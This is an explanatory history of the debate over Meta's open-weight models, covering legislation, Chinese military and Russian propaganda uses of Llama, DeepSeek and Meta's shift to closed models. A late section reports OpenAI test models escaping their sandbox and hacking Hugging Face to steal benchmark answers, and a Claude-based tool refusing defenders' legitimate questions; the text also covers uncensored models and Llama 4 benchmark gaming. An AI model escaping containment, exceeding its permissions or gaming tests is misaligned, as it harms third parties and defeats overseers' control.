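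The July version of the bill also made the original developer responsible for derivative models, meaning copies that other people had fine-tuned. Understanding AI pointed out that Meta could not stop a stranger from removing Llama's refusals, so its lawyers might conclude that the only safe course was not to publish the model. Wiener said at an event that week that he supported open source and did not intend to shut it down. Mowshowitz thought that if the bill stopped a company from releasing a model, somebody should have stopped the release anyway.

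*Understanding AI* compared the rule to making truck manufacturers certify that nobody would ever fill one of their trucks with explosives. The analogy is persuasive for cyberattacks, where a $500 million loss is possible and the same models help defenders. But the bill's supporters were mainly worried about harms on the scale of a pandemic, which a truck bomb can't cause, so a narrower list of harms would have suited their argument better.

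Opposition to the bill was broad. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported that Rob Sherman, a Meta vice-president, wrote to Wiener that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". From the New World, a newsletter whose supporters called themselves "AI Bloomers", said the bill would intentionally destroy open-source AI, and counted Andreessen's firm and more than 140 start-ups among the bill's opponents. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they shared his goals but wanted changes to protect open-source developers. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission and was a critic of the technology giants rather than an accelerationist, also said that open weights helped small companies compete.

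Closed developers also opposed SB 1047. The Markup (2024) described letters against it from Microsoft and Google as well as Meta, and Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, lists OpenAI among the opponents. This fits badly with Zuckerberg's suggestion that closed companies wanted governments to restrain open models for their benefit. If the bill would have protected their business from Llama, they had a reason to support it.

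Wiener narrowed the bill before the final votes. The version that reached the governor would have made developers liable for harm from models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9 on 28 August, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

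Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Accelerationists had won, but Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not use their argument and does not mention open source. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people were using a system for something risky. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. If accepted, his first objection would justify regulating more open models than SB 1047 would have.

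### The ENFORCE Act and the NTIA report

Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act in May 2024. It would have let the Commerce Department require a licence to export certain AI systems. U.S. Congress' *ENFORCE Act* (2024) expressly includes model weights. It applies to systems that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, automate cyberattacks or evade human control. It also applies to any system that someone "could foreseeably" modify to do so, even if the developer had added safeguards, apparently because refusals are easy to remove.

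Posting a file online makes it available abroad, which counts as exporting it. The American Civil Liberties Union and three other rights groups therefore warned in a letter that the bill could amount to a ban on publishing AI systems (ACLU, 2024). Export rules already exempt published software, but only if anyone may pass it on without restriction. Meta, like many AI developers, attaches conditions to its models, so the exemption might not have covered Llama. The Open Source Initiative's complaint about Meta's licence could thus have had legal consequences that neither side had in mind.

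The rights groups also argued that courts treat computer code as protected speech. They acknowledged a dispute about weights, citing the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who thinks weights only instruct machines, whereas people use source code to express ideas to one another. If he is right, the difference between weights and readable code, which weakens Zuckerberg's comparison with Linux, would also weaken the constitutional case for publishing weights.

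McCaul told his colleagues that the bill would control closed systems without affecting open-source models, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). The bill as introduced contained no exception for open-source models. The committee approved it 43 to 3, but it never became law.

The Biden administration published its own conclusions on open weights a week after Zuckerberg's letter. President Biden had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study the issue, and it received 332 public comments. In its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), the agency assessed open models by their marginal risk. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or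 that they never would be. In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) advised the government not to restrict current models, but to monitor for risks and keep the option of restricting later ones.

People on Meta's side used the first half of that finding. Representative Zoe Lofgren of California cited it against SB 1047 in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. But NTIA was writing about existing models, and the bill's threshold was above Meta's largest model. The agency also did not endorse Zuckerberg's claim that open models were safer. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's admission that measuring marginal risks and benefits is "extremely difficult".

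NTIA recognised that, under its plan, evidence of danger might appear only after a dangerous model had been released, which is too late if the model is open. Its best remedy was to track how long open models take to match closed ones. If a closed model is the first to show a dangerous ability, the government has that long to decide whether anyone should publish an open equivalent. The remedy fails if an open model shows the ability first, and Zuckerberg hoped that open models would take the lead.

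### How the forecasts turned out

Zuckerberg wrote that he expected Llama models to become "the most advanced in the industry" starting in 2025, but Llama 4 never held that position. In August 2026, Fortune described Meta as still trying to reassure investors that it could compete with the frontier laboratories. When Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open two months later, it claimed only to have the most capable open-weight model from the United States.

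Zuckerberg's comparison with Linux has proved somewhat more accurate. By late 2026, open models were still useful and fairly close to the best closed ones, but they had not replaced them, and Llama had not become the standard that everyone else built on. Chinese companies produced several of Llama's strongest competitors. Zuckerberg wrote in 2026 that American developers were at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, partly in their access to training data. In 2024 he had not foreseen that China might lead by giving models away.

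Zuckerberg's firmness about openness lasted a year. In July 2025 he said the risks of superintelligence meant Meta would have to be careful about which models it open-sourced, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*. Mowshowitz was also wrong in predicting that Meta would keep releasing its best models until somebody stopped it, though he had allowed that the letter might be mostly talk.

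Zuckerberg again argued against concentrated power in August 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published a reply from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who asked what made Meta think anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable".

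## Llama in Chinese military research and in influence operations

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers tied to China's military had built a tool called ChatBIT on one of Meta's early Llama models. In July, Zuckerberg had argued that closing American models would be pointless because Chinese spies would steal them. Building ChatBIT required no espionage, because copies of the model had circulated since the 2023 leak. Critics of open release could now point to an identified user doing what Meta's terms prohibited, which they had been unable to do in the disputes over spam and anthrax.

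### Which Llama the researchers used

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a June 2024 paper by six researchers. Two worked at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and four at civilian universities in Beijing.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, name their base model as LLaMA-13B, from the first generation. An early version of the Reuters story about the paper identified it as "Llama 2 13B" and dated its release to February 2023, but Llama 2 came out in July of that year. OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* carries a later wording of the story that refers only to an earlier Llama. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also mentions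 Llama 2, but the model he describes, with 13 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text, is the one Meta introduced in February 2023.

Meta had offered that model only to approved researchers, so ChatBIT is evidence about the leak or Meta's vetting rather than the open release of Llama 2. Neither Reuters nor Cheung reported how the team got the weights, which could have come from the leaked files or from an approved applicant.

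### What ChatBIT did and how well it worked

ChatBIT answered questions about military subjects. The researchers wanted it for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news reports and websites. They complained that existing language models invented too many facts for this work, so they collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and fine-tuned LLaMA on them.

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna, the 2023 chatbot based on the same LLaMA model. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both measures count the words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, normally on a scale of 0 to 100. If the reference is "The destroyer carries 96 missiles" and the model answers "The destroyer carries 69 missiles", four of the five words match, so the simplest version of ROUGE gives the answer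 80 even though the number of missiles is wrong. Small gains on such measures may show only that ChatBIT had learned the vocabulary of its military examples, so they don't support the researchers' conclusion that it was more accurate and reliable.

In one of the researchers' examples, a question about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described the lab's work correctly and Vicuna did not, according to Cheung. But developers choose which examples to publish, and a search engine would have answered that question.

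Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT beat models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4, which made it sound close to the frontier. Cheung traces that figure to a claim about Vicuna. ChatBIT's small lead over Vicuna on word matching is not evidence of how it would compare with GPT-4.

The researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. They listed strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as uses to explore in future. According to Mobile World Live, Kyle Miller, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called ChatBIT a simple question-and-answer bot and saw nothing in the paper to suggest it would be very useful to an army.

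Joelle Pineau of Meta was also sceptical, telling Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Her comparison confuses pretraining with fine-tuning. Meta had already pretrained Llama on a trillion tokens, and 100,000 examples are plenty for fine-tuning, since Stanford had made Alpaca with 52,000. The critics' point is that Meta's pretraining made ChatBIT cheap to build, as it had Alpaca. Pineau's question about what the researchers had actually achieved was a stronger objection.

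### Other Chinese military and police work

ChatBIT was one of several such projects. The table lists the main ones that Cheung found in Chinese journals and conference papers, followed by two from patent applications that Haver (2025) examined in *Artificial Eyes* for Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence about security threats.

| Organisation | Model | Intended use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
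| AVIC, a state aircraft maker | Llama 2 | Choosing settings for jamming enemy radar | Simulation, in which scores rose by about 25 to 31% |
| NORINCO, a state arms maker | Llama 2, 70 billion weights | Controlling simulated troops in training exercises | Conference paper |
| Police in Yueqing, Zhejiang | Llama-based models | Summarising reports and setting priorities | Studies of possible use |
| National University of Defense Technology | Llama 2 and Code Llama, 7 billion weights | Processing satellite images | Patent application, October 2024 |
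| Academy of Military Science | Llama, alongside other foreign and Chinese models | Turning English websites into Chinese news briefs | Patent application, December 2024 |

The radar work is closer to combat than ChatBIT was. Llama set the overall strategy, while a second program, trained by trial and error, reacted to the enemy aircraft from moment to moment. However, the improvement was measured in simulator points, and there is no evidence that the method has been used on a real aircraft.

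Cheung concludes that adapting Llama is improving China's defence capabilities. One of his headings describes Llama-based models as "deployed" for policing and electronic warfare, but the work he describes under it consists of studies and simulations. Haver is more cautious. She notes that people who develop or sell such tools have reasons to exaggerate, and considers it unclear how far the PLA will adopt them or whether they will help. The papers and patents are strong evidence that Chinese military researchers used Llama, but only weak evidence that it made the PLA more effective.

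The patents also complicate the case for closed models. One institute of the Academy of Military Science proposed fine-tuning a model through OpenAI's paid service, and another listed GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude beside Llama. These researchers included American models in their plans even when the weights were private, though OpenAI and Anthropic could at least close the researchers' accounts if they identified them.

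### Meta opens Llama to the US military

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". In a statement to Gizmodo, Meta called the role of a "single, and outdated, version" of Llama irrelevant when China was investing heavily in AI and Chinese companies were releasing open models as fast as American ones.

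Within days, Meta announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI and Strengthen Global Security* (Clegg, 2024) named partners including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Scale AI was adapting it to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* names the resulting model as Defense Llama, built on Llama 3.

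Gizmodo saw the announcement as a shift away from Meta's acceptable use policy, which forbade military work. It may not have been a reaction to ChatBIT, since Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, did not mention the Chinese research, and Meta's partners had evidently begun work before the story appeared. Meta had previously said Llama was not for military work, but now permission depended on which country's military wanted to use it. Meta could reasonably prefer its own country's armed forces, but it had no more power than before to stop others from using Llama.

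The advantages Meta advertised to governments would also appeal to a Chinese intelligence officer. Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025), which also covers use by Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends Llama because governments can run it on secure machines, train it on secret data and avoid sending anything to an outside company.

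Clegg's main argument was about competition. He expected that, with or without the United States, the world would settle on one open standard for AI, as much of it had with Linux and Android. He wanted that standard to be American, and warned that China was racing to develop its own open models.

### The CopyCop propaganda network

The clearest case of Llama being used in a live operation is Russian. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) found that a covert network was probably writing articles with an "uncensored" Llama 3. According to the report, the network had set up more than 300 websites that year, most of them posing as local news outlets, to undermine support for Ukraine. Recorded Future attributes the sites to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, working with a Russian think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence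 service.

There is good evidence that the model was some version of Llama. Dougan told a Moscow meeting in January 2025 that he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to retrain Western models on, and he mentioned an uncensored Llama. He later showed French television a script that runs models on a private server. The Washington Post and the US Treasury had separately reported that the GRU paid for his servers.

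The evidence about which copy he used is much weaker. An article on one of the sites included a stray message from the model that put its knowledge cutoff at January 2023. Recorded Future matched this loosely to a Llama model with a March 2023 cutoff, then named the two most popular uncensored versions as candidates. Popularity is a reasonable clue, but it doesn't establish which version was on the server in Russia. Recorded Future also calls the base model Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in others.

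With Llama, the network could generate text without any American company being able to monitor it or cut it off. If Dougan did use one of the popular copies, he did not have to remove the refusals himself. Language models also make it cheap to publish in more languages, and the network had recently added Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

But the articles were mostly filler, real news stories that the model rewrote to make the sites look like working newspapers. The stories intended to do damage, such as fake interviews with whistleblowers, probably came from the think tank and sometimes from Dougan, and pro-Russian influencers then spread them. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's original stories or attracted any mention on social media. Recorded Future considers the network's influence significant but calls the recent changes in its methods, including the use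 of its own models, marginal improvements.

The altered model was not very good at the job either. Some published articles still contained its confused replies to its instructions, and Recorded Future suggests that removing refusals may have made it worse at following instructions. Removing them had also not changed what the model had learned about Ukraine, and Dougan complained that no available model was very good at amplifying Russian news because all of them had a Western bias.

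### A surveillance tool found through ChatGPT

In February 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to people in China. Its investigators inferred the location from the language of the prompts and activity during Chinese business hours, among other signs. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), the users were writing sales pitches for a program to scan Facebook, X and other networks for talk of protests about human rights in China. They claimed in the pitches that reports had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the West.

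One user asked ChatGPT to fix the program's code, which referred most often to the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion weights. This is direct evidence that a programmer intended to use Llama, but not that the tool worked or that any Chinese agency bought it. OpenAI could not verify the pitches, which were meant to impress customers, and did not know whether anyone had run the code.

The operators would have used Llama for reading and summarising, apparently on their own machines. They could probably have replaced it, because the same user's other code referred to Alibaba's Qwen and to a DeepSeek model. OpenAI competes with Meta and had some interest in publicising misuse of Llama, though it was equally open about the group's use of ChatGPT.

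The tool's discovery matters more for the argument about open weights, because investigators learned about it only because its makers took their faulty code to a closed model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) argues that AI developers have a unique view of such activity because they can see what users ask for. Meta could not see what people asked Llama when they ran it on their own computers. More careful operators would have left no trace, so the small number of documented cases is a poor guide to how many exist.

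### Complaints in Congress

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had written to Zuckerberg about the Llama leak in 2023. On 1 April 2025, they and Ron Johnson, the chairman of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, demanded Meta's records on its dealings with China over the previous decade. They also asked for everything about the use of Meta's AI models, including Llama, by the PLA, DeepSeek or any instrument of the Chinese Communist Party.

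The senators' letter asked about models developed by or with Meta. The public announcement from Senator Ron Johnson's office, *Sens. Johnson, Blumenthal, Hawley Open Investigation into Meta*, was less careful. It changed the wording to models developed "by or in collaboration with the CCP", which implies a joint project, though nothing in the ChatBIT research suggests one.

The investigation had begun with a book by Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, who testified on 9 April to a subcommittee chaired by Hawley. Most of her testimony concerned censorship tools and user data. On AI, Wynn-Williams (2025) said that Llama had "contributed significantly" to Chinese advances such as DeepSeek, and that one could draw a "straight line" from briefings Meta gave Chinese officials from 2015 onwards to the military models built on Llama.

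She offered documents on other matters but no evidence for either claim about Llama. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Whistleblower Stokes Congressional Fury Over China Ties* (2025) notes that she left the company in 2017, more than five years before the first Llama, so she did not witness its development or release. It is also hard to see a direct link between what Facebook told officials in 2015 and ChatBIT, because the ChatBIT team needed a copy of the weights and some knowledge of fine-tuning, and both were public by 2023.

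Wynn-Williams's claim about DeepSeek has slightly more support, because DeepSeek did work with Llama. In January 2025 it published small models made by training Llama and Qwen on answers from its own R1 model. In that case, though, DeepSeek was using R1 to improve Llama. To show that Llama had contributed significantly to R1, Wynn-Williams would have needed evidence of what DeepSeek had taken from Llama and how much time that had saved.

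Meta called her testimony false. A spokesman, Ryan Daniels, told reporters that "we do not operate our services in China today", according to The Hill's *Hawley calls on Zuckerberg to appear before Congress following whistleblower testimony*. That reply does not address Llama, which can run on thousands of computers in China even if Meta operates no services there. Two days after the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley invited Zuckerberg to testify under oath. Hawley's subcommittee was still investigating Meta's dealings with China in July 2026, according to his office's *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower* (2026).

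### Had Meta armed a rival?

Critics drew two conclusions from these cases. The first, which has much better evidence than the second, is that licence terms bind only the law-abiding. Cheung called Meta's restrictions "paper tigers", and RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that Meta's ban on military use was hard to enforce once the model was out. The cases fully support this. Chinese military researchers named Llama in signed papers and patent applications, apparently without fear of consequences, and Meta announced no action against them.

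The other conclusion, that Meta had armed a rival, is true only if Llama gave the PLA something useful that it could not easily have got elsewhere. ChatBIT was a weak chatbot that nobody is known to have used. Chinese researchers also complained that Llama had been trained on too little Chinese text and lacked military knowledge.

Meta argued that the model was outdated and that China had its own. This defence holds for ChatBIT because, as Miller pointed out, newer Chinese models were already better than LLaMA-13B. It is weaker as a general defence of open release. Other Chinese teams had moved on to Llama 2, and calling an old model harmless because it is old suggests that a new one might not be. William Hannas, Miller's colleague at Georgetown, made the broader argument to Reuters that Chinese and American scientists work together too closely for anyone to keep China "out of the cookie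 jar". This is persuasive about ideas and methods, but a company can still decide whether to publish a model's weights.

American models may also have offered the PLA more objective analysis than Chinese ones. Haver warns that a model trained to conform to Communist Party ideology could make intelligence analysis less objective. An analyst who wanted a frank assessment of Taiwanese politics might do better with Llama. Researchers at a Chinese police university had the opposite worry, that ChatGPT would bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work.

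### How DeepSeek changed the argument

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025, and the PLA quickly took up its models. By late May, Haver had counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in Chinese military and defence-industry purchasing records, significantly more than for Qwen or other Chinese models. Most of the records dated from March to May. The count includes repeated references to the same documents, and the records don't show what the buyers used the models for. Purchasing records are still better evidence of demand than journal articles, and these show demand for a Chinese product.

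This made it much harder to argue that the United States could hold back the Chinese military by keeping Llama inside the country. Attention in Washington turned to Americans' use of Chinese models. A House hearing on 8 April 2025, the day before Wynn-Williams testified, was called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review* describes concern at the hearing that DeepSeek could collect users' contracts and financial records for the Chinese authorities.

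Defenders of open release had been arguing for competition before R1 appeared, as Clegg's post shows, but they could now point to a Chinese model that people wanted to use. They said that if developers around the world were going to build on free models, it was better for those models to be American. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) called on the United States to lead in open-weight AI. The dispute over Chinese open models continued through 2026.

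R1 also drew attention to distillation, another route by which American technology reached China. A developer using this method trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, as Stanford had done with Alpaca. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Senate there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were using distillation to extract abilities from American models. It works on closed models too, because it needs only their answers, though the owner can look for suspicious accounts and block them.

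The competition argument leaves most of the critics' objection unanswered. R1 showed that China could build a strong open model by 2025, but Llama may still have helped in the two years before. An American open model good enough to win developers away from DeepSeek would also be available to the PLA. Supporters have to accept that drawback and argue that it is small, which is plausible while Chinese models are about as good. That argument would be much harder to make about an American model that was well ahead of China's.

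## Meta's retreat from open release and its return

By early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had ended Llama's lead among open models. Over the next 20 months Meta set conditions under which it would withhold a model, released Llama 4 to a poor reception, switched to closed models and then started publishing weights again. Zuckerberg cited safety as a reason for some of these decisions, but their timing fits commercial pressure better.

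### The 2025 framework and Llama 4

In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which set out when it would withhold a model because of risks from cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. Meta would rate a model "high" risk if the model gave significant help towards a catastrophe but not enough to bring one about, and would keep it inside the company until safeguards reduced the risk. It would rate a model "critical" if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and safeguards could not prevent that, and would stop developing it. Meta could release any model below those levels.

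With the framework, Meta answered the sixth question in the senators' letter of June 2023, in which they asked whether it had a policy on when not to make a model public. The framework was more useful than Zuckerberg's promise that year to reconsider openness near superintelligence, because a model could cross these thresholds long before then. But Meta could use the word "uniquely" to avoid the critical rating. If a rival had already published an equally dangerous model, Meta could say that its own was not unique.

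Llama 4, released in April 2025, drew complaints about its quality. Critics alleged that its training data contained answers to benchmark tests, according to *Life After Llama*. A model that has seen the answers can score well from memory, so its scores are a poor guide to how it would handle new problems. Meta denied training on test questions. However, it had entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick, different from the one it released, on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Because the released model's weights were public, outsiders could test it themselves. Open release had made Meta's claims easier to check, as Zuckerberg had said it would, but in this case the scrutiny embarrassed Meta.

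Meta then rebuilt its AI division. In June 2025 it spent $14.3 billion on a 49 per cent stake in Scale AI, made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer, and offered some recruits pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The closed Muse models

In a July 2025 note introducing the new division's goal of "personal superintelligence", Zuckerberg said Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. According to VentureBeat, he wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He expected it to raise "novel safety concerns" but did not connect them to any particular model or test result. Nolan pointed out a commercial argument for caution as well, since rivals can copy an open model or adapt it for their own products. Zuckerberg had dismissed this argument in 2024 because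 Meta did not depend on selling access to models.

Meta began to move away from open release with the Muse series. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision* describes Meta as prioritizing models it could keep proprietary and charge people to use. Meta launched the first Muse model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, which had received a "middling reaction" from users and in independent rankings.

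The closed release worried developers who had built products on Llama. They could keep using the models they had, but they could no longer count on Meta to release better ones openly.

Meta priced its new models low. *Meta Sparks A Price War* quotes Zuckerberg's complaint that other laboratories' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins", and notes that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue. Cheap access gave customers one benefit of open weights, but it did not let them keep the model or run it privately.

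### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, the site where most developers of open models, including Meta, post their weights. OpenAI had been testing unreleased models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and had switched off their guardrails for the test. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes how a model broke out of the sealed test environment and then into Hugging Face to steal the answers. No one at OpenAI had told the models to do this, and for several days no one there knew about it, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI admitted five days later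 that it was one of its own.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, gave more detail in the Financial Times in September. According to 鲍's Chinese account of the article, *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文：闭源工具失守，安全解法在开源模型*, about 1,200 AI agents were working on OpenAI's challenge, and 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. They left more than 17,000 entries in its security logs but took almost no sensitive data.

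Safety advocates had long predicted that a system would escape from a test and do damage in the real world, and Perrigo reports that many people expected worse attacks to follow. Open models were thought to be three to six months behind the OpenAI models involved. Once they caught up, anyone could have a model with similar hacking abilities and no guardrails, and no company could switch it off.

Supporters of open weights drew a lesson from how Hugging Face investigated the attack. Its staff first used a commercial security tool built on Anthropic's Claude Code, but the tool refused their questions because its guardrails could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker asking for help. They then switched to a model that Nvidia had developed from GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, set their own guardrails and reconstructed the attack. Wolf concluded that the AI community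 should build open models specifically for defence and distribute them before the next attack. Willison thought the incident was the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was making software harder to secure.

The attack is good evidence that a model can be dangerous while its developer still has the only copy, but not that publishing the model would have been safer. OpenAI had removed the guardrails to see what the model could do, and anyone with an open-weight copy could remove them too. OpenAI could also stop its own models once it discovered what had happened.

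Wolf's evidence about defence is more direct, but it supports a narrower conclusion than some people drew from it. His team needed a model that would read attack logs without refusing, but the model didn't have to be as capable as the attacker. Anthropic could meet that need by vetting security teams in advance and relaxing the guardrails for them. An open model requires no approval, so it would also serve a team that has no time to apply during an attack, or a small company that might never be approved.

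### The letter of July 2026

On 24 July, three days after OpenAI's admission, 25 companies and groups published a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the immediate cause was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that was released the previous week and came close to the best American models. PPC Land mentions reports that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models. The signatories feared that these would spread to open weights in general.

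Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Palantir, IBM, Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation among the letter's first signatories. She wrote that the three biggest names missing, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had the most to gain from a crackdown. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to decline. By 3 August, the letter had more than 270 signatories.

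Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the text, in which the signatories argue that open weights let organisations use AI without paying frontier-model prices, keep control of their data and avoid being tied to one supplier. The signatories, including Meta, concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of a model once they release it and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Safety advocates had been making that point since the first Llama leaked.

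The signatories answered that attackers will have advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They added that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The Hugging Face attack supported both arguments about cybersecurity. The letter does not mention biological weapons, against which defence is much slower.

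They also asked for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This would spare harmless models from regulation based on speculation. But as with NTIA's 2024 plan, the evidence might come only after release. By then, as the letter had just acknowledged, the developer can no longer control the weights.

Many signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, and most of the smaller companies build products on those models. Fortune (2026) reported that Xi Jinping was promoting openness and opposing restrictions at the same time, which made it awkward to present open weights as an American cause. It is harder to explain by self-interest why OpenAI and Google signed, since restrictions would have hurt their cheapest competitors. However, signing did not oblige them to publish anything, and it spared them the criticism Anthropic received.

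### Anthropic's separate position

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Some people had accused it of wanting one to protect its sales. Anthropic proposed keeping powerful chips away from authoritarian governments, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

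Amodei disputed the assumption that defenders would benefit as much as attackers. He worried that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against that weapon would take years even if everything went well. He wanted developers to settle the question by testing each model before release.

A testing requirement differs from a ban because a harmless open model would pass. In practice it would still be stricter for open models, because their developers could not fix a failed test by adding filters, since users can delete them. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its leading models, so it would lose little from such a rule. That is a reason to look closely at how regulators would set the tests, but it does not rebut Amodei's argument about vaccines.

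### Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay

Zuckerberg published his own case on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay. On the same day, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks" (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). The essay is mainly about the balance of power, whereas much of his 2024 letter was about Linux and Meta's costs.

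He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity, where universal access to superintelligence would let people find and fix the flaws in every system. In his view, no single superintelligence could serve everyone, because people want incompatible things. He concludes that the safest arrangement is many AI agents, each loyal to its owner, that keep one another in check.

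The lawyer example works because a court has a judge, both sides get to reply, and the loser can usually appeal, but a person attacked with a new virus has none of these protections. Zuckerberg accepts that biology differs from hacking and suggests controlling the physical production of dangerous materials and approving treatments faster. He thinks bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have seldom done so. He would "adjust our strategy" if harmful examples began to appear, though this would not affect the copies of Muse Glimmer that people had already downloaded.

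He also says his balance could fail if an AI system that improves itself learned to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same computers, because it could then outweigh everyone else combined. To prevent this, he proposes that Meta and other companies devote the large majority of their computing to people's own goals. By his own figures, that might not be enough. If a self-improving system had 1 per cent of the world's computing and became 100 times as efficient, it would have the equivalent of 100 units against 99 for everyone else. Everyone else would keep up only if they received the same improvements, and he does not explain how they would.

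Zuckerberg made a more concrete offer on governance, under which Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check each release against them. He wrote that it was in nobody's interest for him to be the sole decision-maker. The plan is better than having the chief executive decide alone, but Zuckerberg controls Meta through his shares, and the directors would be checking criteria that the company had drafted.

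Some critics, including people who agreed with part of the essay, thought it served Meta's interests. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI. Lane said people need it to protect voting systems and other public services from hackers, but that if everyone used AI designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if all of it were open. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute objected more broadly. He cited recent cases in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies, and called on governments to pause advanced AI development.

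### Muse Spark Open

Meta released the larger model on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the version Zuckerberg had promised nine weeks earlier. The model has 816 billion weights and can take in about a million tokens at once. Meta built it mainly for programming and for long tasks that it carries out with little supervision.

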